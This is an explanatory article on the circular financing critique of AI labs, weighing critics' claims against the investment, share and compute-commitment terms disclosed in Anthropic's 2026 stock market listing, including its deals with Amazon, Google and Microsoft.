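# The circular financing critique of AI labs and Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

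## What is circular financing, and what did Anthropic offer the public?

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier gives or lends money to a customer that spends it, directly or indirectly, on the supplier's products. Since 2025 commentators have applied the term mainly to the artificial intelligence industry, where chip designers and cloud companies own parts of the businesses that buy from them. One of these businesses is Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 that makes the AI model Claude. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq. Critics say the industry's growth and valuations depend partly on the same money circulating between suppliers and customers. Anthropic's listing made many of the underlying contracts public.

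### Why an AI lab buys from its shareholders

AI labs train large models and sell access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) places the labs at the end of a supply chain. Hardware vendors such as Nvidia design and sell specialised chips, and cloud providers install them in data centres and rent out the capacity to customers, including the labs. A lab's largest costs are skilled staff and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

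Training a model takes a great deal of compute before the model earns anything, and the finished model uses more compute each time a customer sends it a request. Labs also have to keep training new models, because customers soon move on from old ones. According to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, each new Claude model has to be bigger than the last for Anthropic to stay ahead, and models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter.

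Large customers usually negotiate their cloud contracts instead of paying by the hour. These contracts often include a minimum commitment, which the customer must pay over the contract's life whether or not it uses the capacity. In late October 2026, Kitson put Anthropic's commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more for rented chips and servers, and wrote that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double the total. Three weeks later, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that leases and other deals covered $900 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. The larger figure appears to include agreements that the smaller one omits.

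Few companies can supply compute on that scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the global cloud market, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, and a handful of firms dominate chip design and manufacture. All three cloud companies and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic. An investor-supplier is a company that both holds a financial stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power or hardware.

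In an essay on circular deals republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith explains the overlap through the cost of capital, which is what a company pays investors and lenders for the use of their money. A listed giant can borrow or sell stock more easily than a private lab can, so it raises money cheaply and passes some of it to the lab. In return, it gets a buyer for its products and a share in the lab's future. Smith was writing about Nvidia and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but his reasoning applies equally well to Anthropic before its listing. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 (Nolan, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, 2026). Part of Amazon's money went in as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares and therefore gain value when the borrower's shares do.

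An AI lab can depend heavily on one company that is both its investor and its supplier. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its shareholders. The newsletter used figures made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, not an official filing.

### Circular financing, vendor financing and sham trades

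Definitions of circular financing differ mostly in emphasis. The technology site Built In uses the term when the supplier is also a major investor. The research firm IDC (2026) focuses on the money, which both buys a stake in the customer and pays the vendor. IDC describes the resulting revenue growth as "real but not clean".

The loop can run through a third company. In autumn 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had a $300 billion data-centre deal with Oracle, and Oracle was spending billions on Nvidia's chips. Some of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI could therefore return to Nvidia through Oracle's chip purchases.

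US regulators have used a narrower term, "circular spending". In January 2025, staff of the FTC, the federal competition and consumer protection agency, published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agency uses the term for a requirement that the lab spend part of the investment on the investor's products. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI involved credits for Microsoft's cloud. Circular financing in the wider sense also includes cases where the lab is free to buy elsewhere but still spends the money with its investor.

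Vendor financing is the older and broader name for credit or investment that a seller gives a buyer to help it buy. Smith's example is General Motors, which has a lending arm for people who want its cars. A GM car loan fits the literal definition of circular financing, because the money GM lends comes back to it as a sale. Hardly anyone objects, because the driver repays the loan from wages that have nothing to do with GM. The driver also owes a fixed sum on fixed dates, whereas a supplier that takes shares in its customer has no repayment date, and that customer's income may not yet cover its purchases. Circular financing therefore differs from ordinary vendor financing by degree, depending on how much money the customer earns from people outside the loop.

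The arrangement can be risky even when the product is real. During the telecoms boom of the 1990s, equipment makers financed carriers that bought real optical equipment. The carriers defaulted when traffic and prices fell short, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

Sham trades, or round-tripping, are different. Smith gives the hypothetical example of two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. Both report higher revenue and neither is better off, but an investor who looks only at sales may fund them both. The secret collusion makes this illegal. A milder version can happen legally and by accident when many startups sell mainly to other startups.

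Smith concludes that the AI deals are closer to vendor financing, because OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips it needs for its business, Nvidia does not buy a matching amount of AI services in return, and a listed company has to disclose its accounts. The points about real need and disclosure also apply to Anthropic. The point about one-way payment applies less well, because Amazon and Google also resell Claude to their own cloud customers, so money passes in both directions. Still, the chips run, and people use the models. Some writers, including Built In, call all of these deals "round-trip" transactions, which suggests a fraud that the definition of circular financing does not imply.

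### An invented example

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab that has no customers yet. The lab spends all the money on the cloud company's compute, which costs $6 billion to provide. For simplicity, assume the cloud company pays those costs in cash within the year and keeps the shares on its books at the price it paid.

The $10 billion leaves the cloud company as an investment and returns as a sale. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, but it has $6 billion less cash because it paid that amount to others in running costs. It also holds a stake in the lab that it values at $10 billion. The lab received $10 billion and spent all of it, so its cash is unchanged. It records no revenue and a $10 billion loss. It owns a trained model, but it will normally have recorded the cost of training as research spending, not as an asset.

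In a variation on this example, the lab has $15 billion of sales to outside customers in the same year and can serve them with the same compute.

| Billions of dollars | Cloud company, in both cases | Lab without outside sales | Lab with $15 billion of outside sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Costs | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | +4 | −10 | +5 |
| Change in cash | −6 | 0 | +15 |
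| New asset besides cash | Stake recorded at 10 | None | None |

The cloud company's column is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only its accounts for the year cannot tell whether the lab has thriving customers or none.

Combining the two companies' accounts shows the difference, because the sale of compute between them cancels out. Without outside customers, the pair has spent $6 billion and earned nothing. With outside customers, it has earned $15 billion on the same costs, a profit of $9 billion, and the lab can pay next year's compute bill from sales without new investment.

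In the case without customers, the cloud company has in effect swapped $6 billion of electricity, staff and equipment for shares that it records at $10 billion. It comes out ahead only if those shares turn out to be worth more than $6 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI models, describes how a figure like the $10 billion arises: the cloud company invests at a valuation it declares itself, then collects revenue as the lab spends the money. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and an investment, which the Financial Times called a "double blow" in *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* (2026).

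Outside sales also make it harder to say whose money paid for the compute. The lab had $25 billion available and spent $10 billion of it with the cloud company. One analyst could trace the invested $10 billion back to the cloud company and call the whole purchase circular, while another could call none of it circular because the $15 billion from customers more than covered the bill. Splitting the bill in proportion to the two sources of money makes 40 percent of it circular. Any estimate of how circular a real company's spending is depends on a similar choice of method.

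A lab with good sales still needs investors if it keeps expanding. Suppose it has signed minimum commitments of $40 billion for the following year and its sales stay at $15 billion. Those sales and the $15 billion it has in hand leave it $10 billion short. The cloud company then risks losing part of the sale unless it invests again or someone else invests.

### What Anthropic sold

Before selling shares to the public, a company discloses its finances and risks in a prospectus, which in the United States is filed on Form S-1. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, and figures from a draft appeared in the press in late September. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. The first of its November amendments, on 2 November, added third-quarter results, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic set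 the share price on 18 November, and trading began the next day.

Demand allowed Anthropic to raise both the size and the price of the offer. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but settled on 980 million at $83, as Krudy reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The banks running the sale then exercised an option to buy another 147 million. According to Anthropic's (2026) closing statement of 20 November, the public offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders.

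That money bought 1.127 billion shares, about 8 percent of those outstanding, but little control over the company. These are Class A shares, with one vote each. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

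Two valuations circulated at the offering price of $83 a share, and both are correct. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) multiplied that price by the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, excluding those covered by the banks' option, and got about $1.10 trillion. The $1.5 trillion in most headlines is the fully diluted value, which also counts shares that Anthropic could still issue to employees, note holders and others.

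Alongside the public sale, seven companies from Anthropic's supply chain bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same $83: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This was roughly 22 percent of the new money Anthropic raised. Some of it can return to these investors directly when Anthropic pays them for cloud services or hardware. Micron and TSMC make the memory and processors inside the machines Anthropic uses, so any money that returns to them will mostly pass through other companies first.

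## What did critics say before the listing?

On 9 October 2026, seventeen days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, Nigel Green, who runs the international investment advice firm deVere Group, warned that the listing would pass the AI industry's circular financing on to ordinary investors. Gibson (2026) reported the warning on the South African technology site IT-Online in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*. When the prospectus came out, Green called the offer "nuts", which Gibson (2026) reported on 27 October in *Anthropic IPO slammed as ‘nuts’ by financial advisor*.

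Both articles consist almost entirely of deVere's statements. Green (2026) had published nearly the same text as the 27 October article under his own name a day earlier, in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO asks the public to carry the risk*. His firm also has a commercial interest. An August statement, relayed by Gibson (2026) in *Is Anthropic’s $2trn bet Wall Street’s biggest gamble of the year?*, ended by recommending that investors seek professional advice. In an earlier Sharecafe piece, *Increase AI exposure despite geopolitical tensions*, Green urged investors to put more money into AI, though Finance News Network's *AI whiplash forces investors to face deVere’s long-standing warnings* credits deVere with more than six months of warnings about AI valuations. His argument may still be right, but it needs checking against better sources than his own statements.

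### Green's case, claim by claim

The October warning combines four claims:

1. Suppliers' money pays for the labs' purchases of chips and compute.
2. The suppliers report those purchases as growth.
3. That growth supports the labs' valuations, including Anthropic's.
4. The public buys in last and bears the loss if the spending slows.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Suppliers could fund every purchase a lab makes, and its valuation could still be fair if enough outside customers paid for its models. A company with no supplier money could also list at too high a price.

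Green added that much of the suppliers' money was now borrowed. For the first time, the five largest cloud companies were about to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. Debt had funded 9 percent of that spending in fiscal 2024 and 32 percent by mid-2026. Green also cited a Bank of England warning about "circular arrangements" and compared the boom to telecoms suppliers' lending around 2000.

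His example is Nvidia and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Nvidia holds a stake of nearly $21 billion in SpaceX. SpaceX equips its AI data centres only with Nvidia hardware, and it was reportedly seeking another $40 billion, mostly through bonds, to buy more. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $84.5 billion to rent computing capacity through 2029, and SpaceX records the rent as revenue. The $84.5 billion figure rose to $120.5 billion in the public prospectus.

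In this example, some of Nvidia's money returns to Nvidia when SpaceX buys the chips. Anthropic's rent comes later, from outside that loop. The rent is circular only if Anthropic pays it with money from Nvidia or another supplier, which Green does not show. If the money comes from Claude's customers, the rent is ordinary income that helps SpaceX repay its bondholders.

Amazon and Google would have been a more direct example, since both were investors in Anthropic as well as suppliers to it, and they were larger suppliers. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, summarised Reuters reports on the leaked draft prospectus, which put Anthropic's commitments at $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Dina listed the SpaceX agreements among those Anthropic could leave more easily.

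The claim about valuation also has a gap. Compute is revenue for the supplier but a cost for Anthropic, so circular purchases can inflate SpaceX's or Nvidia's sales without adding to Anthropic's. The loop could support Anthropic's own valuation only in other ways. Suppliers might buy Claude themselves, or set a high share price in a private funding round. They might also pay for capacity that Anthropic could not otherwise afford. Anthropic's customers would then be real, but its sales to them would depend on continued funding.

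### Which revenue belongs beside $2 trillion?

Green compared a $2 trillion valuation with revenue of $4.6 billion, a multiple of about 435. The revenue figure was for 2025 and came from the leaked draft, as Nolan (2026) had reported in September in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Anthropic had not set the $2 trillion valuation. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors*, the Financial Times had reported that investors expected the company to seek at least that much, and six of Anthropic's backers had told the newspaper that its growth could justify more than double its previous valuation.

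Anthropic's 2025 revenue was a poor baseline by October 2026. In mid-August, Fortune (2026) had already published a preliminary revenue figure of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, over twice the revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic then told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and it gave the figure as $17.0 billion in its amended prospectus of 2 November.

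The research firm Sacra quotes exact numbers from the filing. Anthropic recorded $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It recorded $4.59 billion in all of 2025, including $2.55 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter. The total for the latest twelve months is therefore $35.28 billion.

| Revenue measure | Billions of dollars | $2 trillion as a multiple of it |
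|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | 4.6 | 435 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | 35.3 | 57 |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised | 46.2 | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 67.8 | 29 |

Annualised revenue scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. Green had objected to it in August because it projects a full year from a few strong months. He pointed out that a temporary Commerce Department restriction on Anthropic's top models in June had slowed growth almost at once. That is a fair objection to the multiple of 29, especially as quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent between the second and third quarters. The twelve-month figure avoids the problem by counting only recorded revenue, but it understates the current size of a company growing this fast. Even on that stricter measure, the multiple is less than a seventh of Green's.

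IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Could Set AI Boom's Price as Bubble Fears Grow* (2026) noted that the valuation also came down, to about $1.5 trillion at the final offer price. That is about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, or a little over 42 times revenue for the latest twelve months. In August Green had described two listed AI companies, Palantir and Nebius, as trading at 40 to 55 times revenue and attracting short sellers. By the twelve-month measure, Anthropic's offer price was at the lower end of a range he already thought was too high.

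The correction weakens the claim about valuation. Green had used the small revenue figure as evidence that little revenue supported the price, but revenue over the latest twelve months was more than seven times as high. The correction does not affect the claims about suppliers' money and reported growth, because a valuation multiple does not show where a lab gets the money for its compute. Higher revenue also does not show how much of the demand is, in his phrase, "the same dollars doing laps", because that depends on who the customers are.

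His $518 billion figure for Anthropic's commitments on cloud services, computing and infrastructure was also out of date within weeks, but in this case the newer figure adds to his concern. The November amendment raised the total to $895.4 billion, according to Nolan, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The claim that the public buys last and bears the loss is partly right. Public investors bought after the private ones, at a far higher price than the early backers had paid. But Green predicted that the losses would spare "the backers who've already cashed out", and few backers cashed out in the offering. Nearly all the money raised from the public went to Anthropic, and several of its suppliers bought shares at the same price as the public. Most existing shareholders' shares would therefore also lose value if the price fell, although it would have to fall much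 further before the early backers had less than they paid.

By 27 October Green had adopted the newer revenue figures and dropped the loop argument. He now asked who would carry the risk if Anthropic's spending outran its revenue. He acknowledged that most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. He complained that shareholders would get little control and no dividend for the foreseeable future, and that index funds and pension schemes might automatically buy the shares for savers who had never chosen them.

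He also objected to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which had received 5 percent of the company's shares. The board can add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, so existing shareholders' stakes can shrink as the company succeeds. These objections don't depend on circular financing, and would apply equally to a company that had the same contracts but no suppliers among its shareholders.

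### How the charge reached Anthropic

Green had already accused other companies of circular financing. In *AI trade dangerously financing itself, China just found the exit*, a deVere Group press release of 28 July 2026, he described the loop that runs from Nvidia through OpenAI and Oracle back to Nvidia, and added Microsoft as a second cloud company buying Nvidia's chips. He called this an "accounting trick" that counts the same dollar as revenue three times.

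Each dollar in that loop is counted in two sales, one by a cloud company to OpenAI and one by Nvidia to the cloud company. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is not revenue for anyone. Counting a dollar twice is normal in a supply chain. When someone buys a loaf, the baker and the miller both record revenue from it. This loop is unusual because Nvidia, in the miller's position, helped to fund the customer.

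The press release ended with a better test. Green told investors to ask where a company's revenue comes from, and whether its customer would still buy if the supplier stopped funding it.

He also treated Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI as a commitment, although the plan, which critics used as their standard example of a circular deal, had stalled months earlier. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes it as a letter of intent that stalled in February 2026 amid scrutiny. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, called the outcome both a warning and a partial reduction of the risk.

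The same paper cautions that analysts' count of more than $800 billion in circular arrangements across the industry combined deals of very different legal strength, which overstates how much money is certain to move. OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle was a reported contract with undisclosed terms, while its $90 billion agreement with the chipmaker AMD was an announcement. Oracle's backlog (contracted sales not yet delivered) was an audited $523 billion, but it included other customers. Anthropic's $518 billion was firmer than most of these because, according to Dina, the company either could not cancel about 80 percent of it or had to pay regardless of usage.

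Matsuoka thought Anthropic was better placed than OpenAI in one of his two most likely scenarios, because it rented ageing equipment cheaply instead of owning new equipment bought at peak prices. His example was Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. He wrote that in July, but by November Anthropic was relying heavily on expensive short-term compute and had committed to dedicated long-term infrastructure, so the advantage may be smaller than he thought.

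*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, published in March 2026, had already made the circular financing critique of Anthropic in a section on the "hyperscaler circular economy". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The paper describes two blocs, in which Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. An ordinary venture investor presses a young company to spend less on infrastructure. An investor that also sells the infrastructure earns revenue when the company spends more, so it doesn't apply that pressure. Each private valuation then becomes the minimum for the next funding round.

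The paper cites as evidence that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, while Amazon was both a major investor and Anthropic's main infrastructure supplier. But the paper also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $3 billion in May 2025 to about $9 billion in December. Investors with no compute to sell might also have paid much more for a company growing that fast. Separating the two explanations would require knowing who set the price in each funding round and whether independent investors paid it.

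The paper goes further than Green in explaining why the public buys last. It compares private funding to a game of hot potato, in which each buyer accepts the previous price and expects to pass the shares on. A listing ends the game because independent investors reprice the company on its finances. The paper adds that there is "no next buyer after the public market", which is too strong, since shareholders can still sell on any trading day. But after a listing, a supplier can no longer set the valuation by agreeing a price in a private round.

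### Objections that need no loop

Other critics thought the AI labs were overpriced even if all their customers were genuine, because those customers might leave or pay less. In June 2026, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued in *The short seller’s argument* that companies were struggling to earn a return on AI and that cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, worked just as well. He estimated that such models were pushing down the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year. He also noted that Oracle had leased data centres for 15 to 19 years, while its customer contracts often ran for five.

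Anthropic's results since then support only part of that argument. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, which makes it unlikely that customers were losing interest. But Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests Anthropic was under pressure to lower prices.

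A narrower concern was how Anthropic measured its sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) advised investors to ignore the annualised figures circulated while the company was private and wait for the accounts. The gap between those figures and the accounts turned out to be modest, at least for the third quarter. Sacra put annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October, and Anthropic's recorded revenue for the quarter works out at $67.8 billion a year.

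The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) raised the concern that Anthropic's listing and other large ones expected around the same time could together offer more shares than investors wanted to buy. Anthropic planned to raise as much as $100 billion.

The most precise test came from PitchBook (2026), a data firm that covers private companies. It calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, and PitchBook estimated it at about 44 percent in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent. The revenue target is five to seven times Anthropic's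 annualised third-quarter revenue, and it assumes a valuation about a third lower than the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic eventually sold its shares.

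## How does money move between Anthropic and Amazon, Google and Microsoft?

Most of the critics wrote before they could read the contracts. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, it attached 33 exhibits, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Rijo lists no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft among the exhibits, so the public terms of those contracts come from Anthropic's summary in the prospectus.

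Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spending a minimum amount on compute from each of them. They also use and resell Claude, so some of their money reaches Anthropic as revenue. How circular these arrangements are depends partly on whether one payment is a condition of the other.

### The FTC's account in January 2025

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the partnerships required the labs to spend a large portion of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services. The FTC's staff based the report on information that the agency had ordered both the labs and the cloud companies to hand over.

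The staff thought this might be a way for cloud companies to limit their losses. In the invented example of the lab without customers, the cloud company put in $10 billion but risked only $6 billion, the cost of providing the compute.

The investments were small by the standards of 2026. Public reports and company statements put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. Microsoft had instead invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI.

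The staff report does not show how much of that money Anthropic had to spend with Amazon or Google. The staff combined or anonymised the companies' information to protect trade secrets, and warned that some terms might not apply to every partnership. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in".

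### Amazon

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through loans, putting $8.0 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to the Amazon quarterly report that Cape Fear Advisors examined. The notes pay no interest because Amazon expected to receive shares. Some have converted, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the other $6.2 billion stayed as debt because converting it would have taken Amazon past a 12 percent ownership limit.

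In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives Amazon's total investment as $18 billion, again from a quarterly report. That is $5 billion more than the notes and the April purchase combined. Amazon probably invested the difference in the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic closed in May.

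The April agreement also lets Anthropic draw up to $15 billion more, $5 billion at a time, as it meets compute-capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Amazon. Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon receives shares for each amount Anthropic draws. If those shares would put Amazon over the ownership limit, the money remains an interest-free loan.

In the same month, Anthropic committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that this is about $11 billion a year if spread evenly.

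The milestones are the clearest link between investment and purchases in any of the three relationships. They also reverse the order that the FTC's staff described, in which a lab receives money and must then spend it with the investor. Anthropic's capacity at Amazon has to grow before Amazon provides the money. Anthropic blacked out the milestones, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spending releases each $5 billion. But the three installments together come to less than 14 percent of the $110.0 billion minimum, so most of the money for that contract has to come from elsewhere.

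When the old notes mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose a set-off, deducting the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Suppose Amazon owed Anthropic $3 billion for Claude and held $2 billion of matured notes. It could settle both by paying $1 billion. Anthropic would still have made $3 billion of sales, but Amazon would have supplied $2 billion of the cash years earlier, as a loan. In that case, money Amazon had lent Anthropic would be paying for Anthropic's own product. This kind of circularity could support Anthropic's revenue as well as its suppliers'.

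Amazon has little reason to use the clause while the shares trade anywhere near the offering price. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the notes convert at about $3.37 a share. At $83 a share, the stock issued on conversion would be worth about 25 times the debt. If the price fell below $3.37, the notes still outstanding would convert at the lower price and give Amazon more shares.

The ownership limit also restrains Amazon less than it seems to, because it delays when Amazon receives its shares but lets Amazon keep the gain on all of them. At the listing, notes for 293 million shares converted, and notes for another 1.55 billion stayed outstanding. The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter as room opens up under the limit. Amazon can waive the limit but has chosen not to.

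After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares, above a 12 percent limit, probably because the limit uses a broader share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12 percent of about 16.1 billion, but only 13.2 billion were outstanding. If all of its notes had converted, Amazon would have owned 23.6 percent.

### Google

Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. By June 2026 it owned roughly 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026). The prospectus gives Google's ownership limit as 14.99 percent.

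The companies agreed to the larger sums in March 2026. Fortune, which dated the commitment to April, reported that it consisted of $10 billion immediately and $30 billion that depended on milestones. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, $20 billion of the $30 billion was still available. Google had probably invested the other $10 billion in the May funding round, as with Amazon's extra $5 billion.

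Anthropic can request the remaining money until December 2030, and it had drawn none by 30 June. Zinner reports that Anthropic has to reach targets for revenue over the preceding twelve months, and that Google can postpone the funding linked to them. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets. According to Zinner, access to the money also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties.

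Then Google bought $10.0 billion of shares at the listing, using an option it already held. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains that any purchase under the option reduces the remaining financing by the same amount, so about $10 billion should now be left. The purchase therefore replaced money Google had already offered and shouldn't be counted as additional support from a supplier. Anthropic did benefit, because it received the $10 billion at once, without having to meet a revenue target.

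Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services between April 2026 and July 2033. The amendment of 2 November raised this figure from the $114.5 billion given in the October filing. The companies signed the hosting contract in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, for delivery from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, but the final amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and conditions for deploying it. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments. Google is only one of the providers, so adding the estimate to the $121.3 billion would overstate what Google stands to receive.

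Zinner notes that an earlier press report gave a quite different figure for Google Cloud, $200 billion over five years. The prospectus does not show whether that figure covered the same agreements.

Google's investment and its cloud contract date from the same month, but the reported conditions do not make one depend directly on the other. Anthropic can meet a revenue target by selling Claude, wherever Claude runs. The condition about third-party compute agreements is harder to judge, because the published terms do not rule out that those third parties supply TPU capacity. If they do, Google's money would support demand for its own chips through other companies, making the link between the investment and the contract closer than it appears.

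Google's parent company, Alphabet, discloses a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company" in its 2026 filings. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) matched the commitment to Anthropic by comparing both companies' filings. It also found that the cloud contract's annual value was only about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

### Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in Anthropic through a joint deal with Nvidia. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its funding round that month included some of this investment.

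Of Anthropic's deals with the three cloud companies, the Microsoft deal looked most like an exchange, because the companies announced the investments and the purchase together. It also formed a loop, in which Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute, and Microsoft needs Nvidia's chips to provide it. But even if Microsoft and Nvidia invested the full $15 billion, that would cover only half of Anthropic's original $30 billion order.

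Since then, the order has grown faster than Microsoft's investment. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion in the filing of 2 November 2026 and at least $47.2 billion in the final prospectus of 19 November. Microsoft bought another $1.0 billion of shares at the listing, about 2 percent of that minimum. The contract runs from November 2026 to June 2033, so it began about nine months after the first part of Microsoft's investment arrived.

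No reported term makes Microsoft's investment depend on Anthropic's use of Azure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Broadcom, Google and Amazon, but not Microsoft, as the partners that have offered Anthropic further financing.

Nvidia bought $10.0 billion of shares at the listing, the same amount it had promised a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors suggests the purchase fulfilled that promise, but says this is its own inference. That inference may be only partly right, because some of the money promised in 2025 had already been invested in February.

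### How closely the payments depend on each other

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested or lent so far | $18 billion | At least $22.5 billion | $1 billion at the listing and up to $5 billion before it |
| Further financing on offer | Up to $15 billion | About $10 billion | None reported |
| Conditions for that financing | Compute-capacity milestones with Amazon | Revenue targets and terms in third-party compute agreements | None |
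| Anthropic's minimum spending | At least $110.0 billion | At least $121.3 billion | At least $47.2 billion |
| Contract period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |

In the deals that the FTC's staff studied, the labs had to spend part of the investment with the investor. By late 2026, Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to each company was well over twice what that company had invested in Anthropic or offered it. Anthropic could spend every dollar from Amazon on Amazon's services and still need other money for most of its $110.0 billion minimum, so a clause requiring it to spend the investment there would add little.

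Anthropic also depends more on its suppliers than they do on it. Amazon can withhold money if Anthropic's capacity does not grow as planned, and Google can postpone money if revenue disappoints. Neither is a reported ground for Anthropic to cancel its cloud contracts, so in a bad year it could lose access to the financing and still owe the minimum payments. The financing is therefore a weak safeguard, and critics who say the suppliers are propping up Anthropic overstate how much support the suppliers have promised in a downturn.

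Anthropic may never need the rest of the money. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering added more. Much of that $131.9 billion came from selling shares, including to these companies.

The investments give the cloud companies little formal control. FTC staff found that some partnerships gave the investor consultation rights or influence through a board seat. At Anthropic, investors that also supply the company hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become ordinary voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

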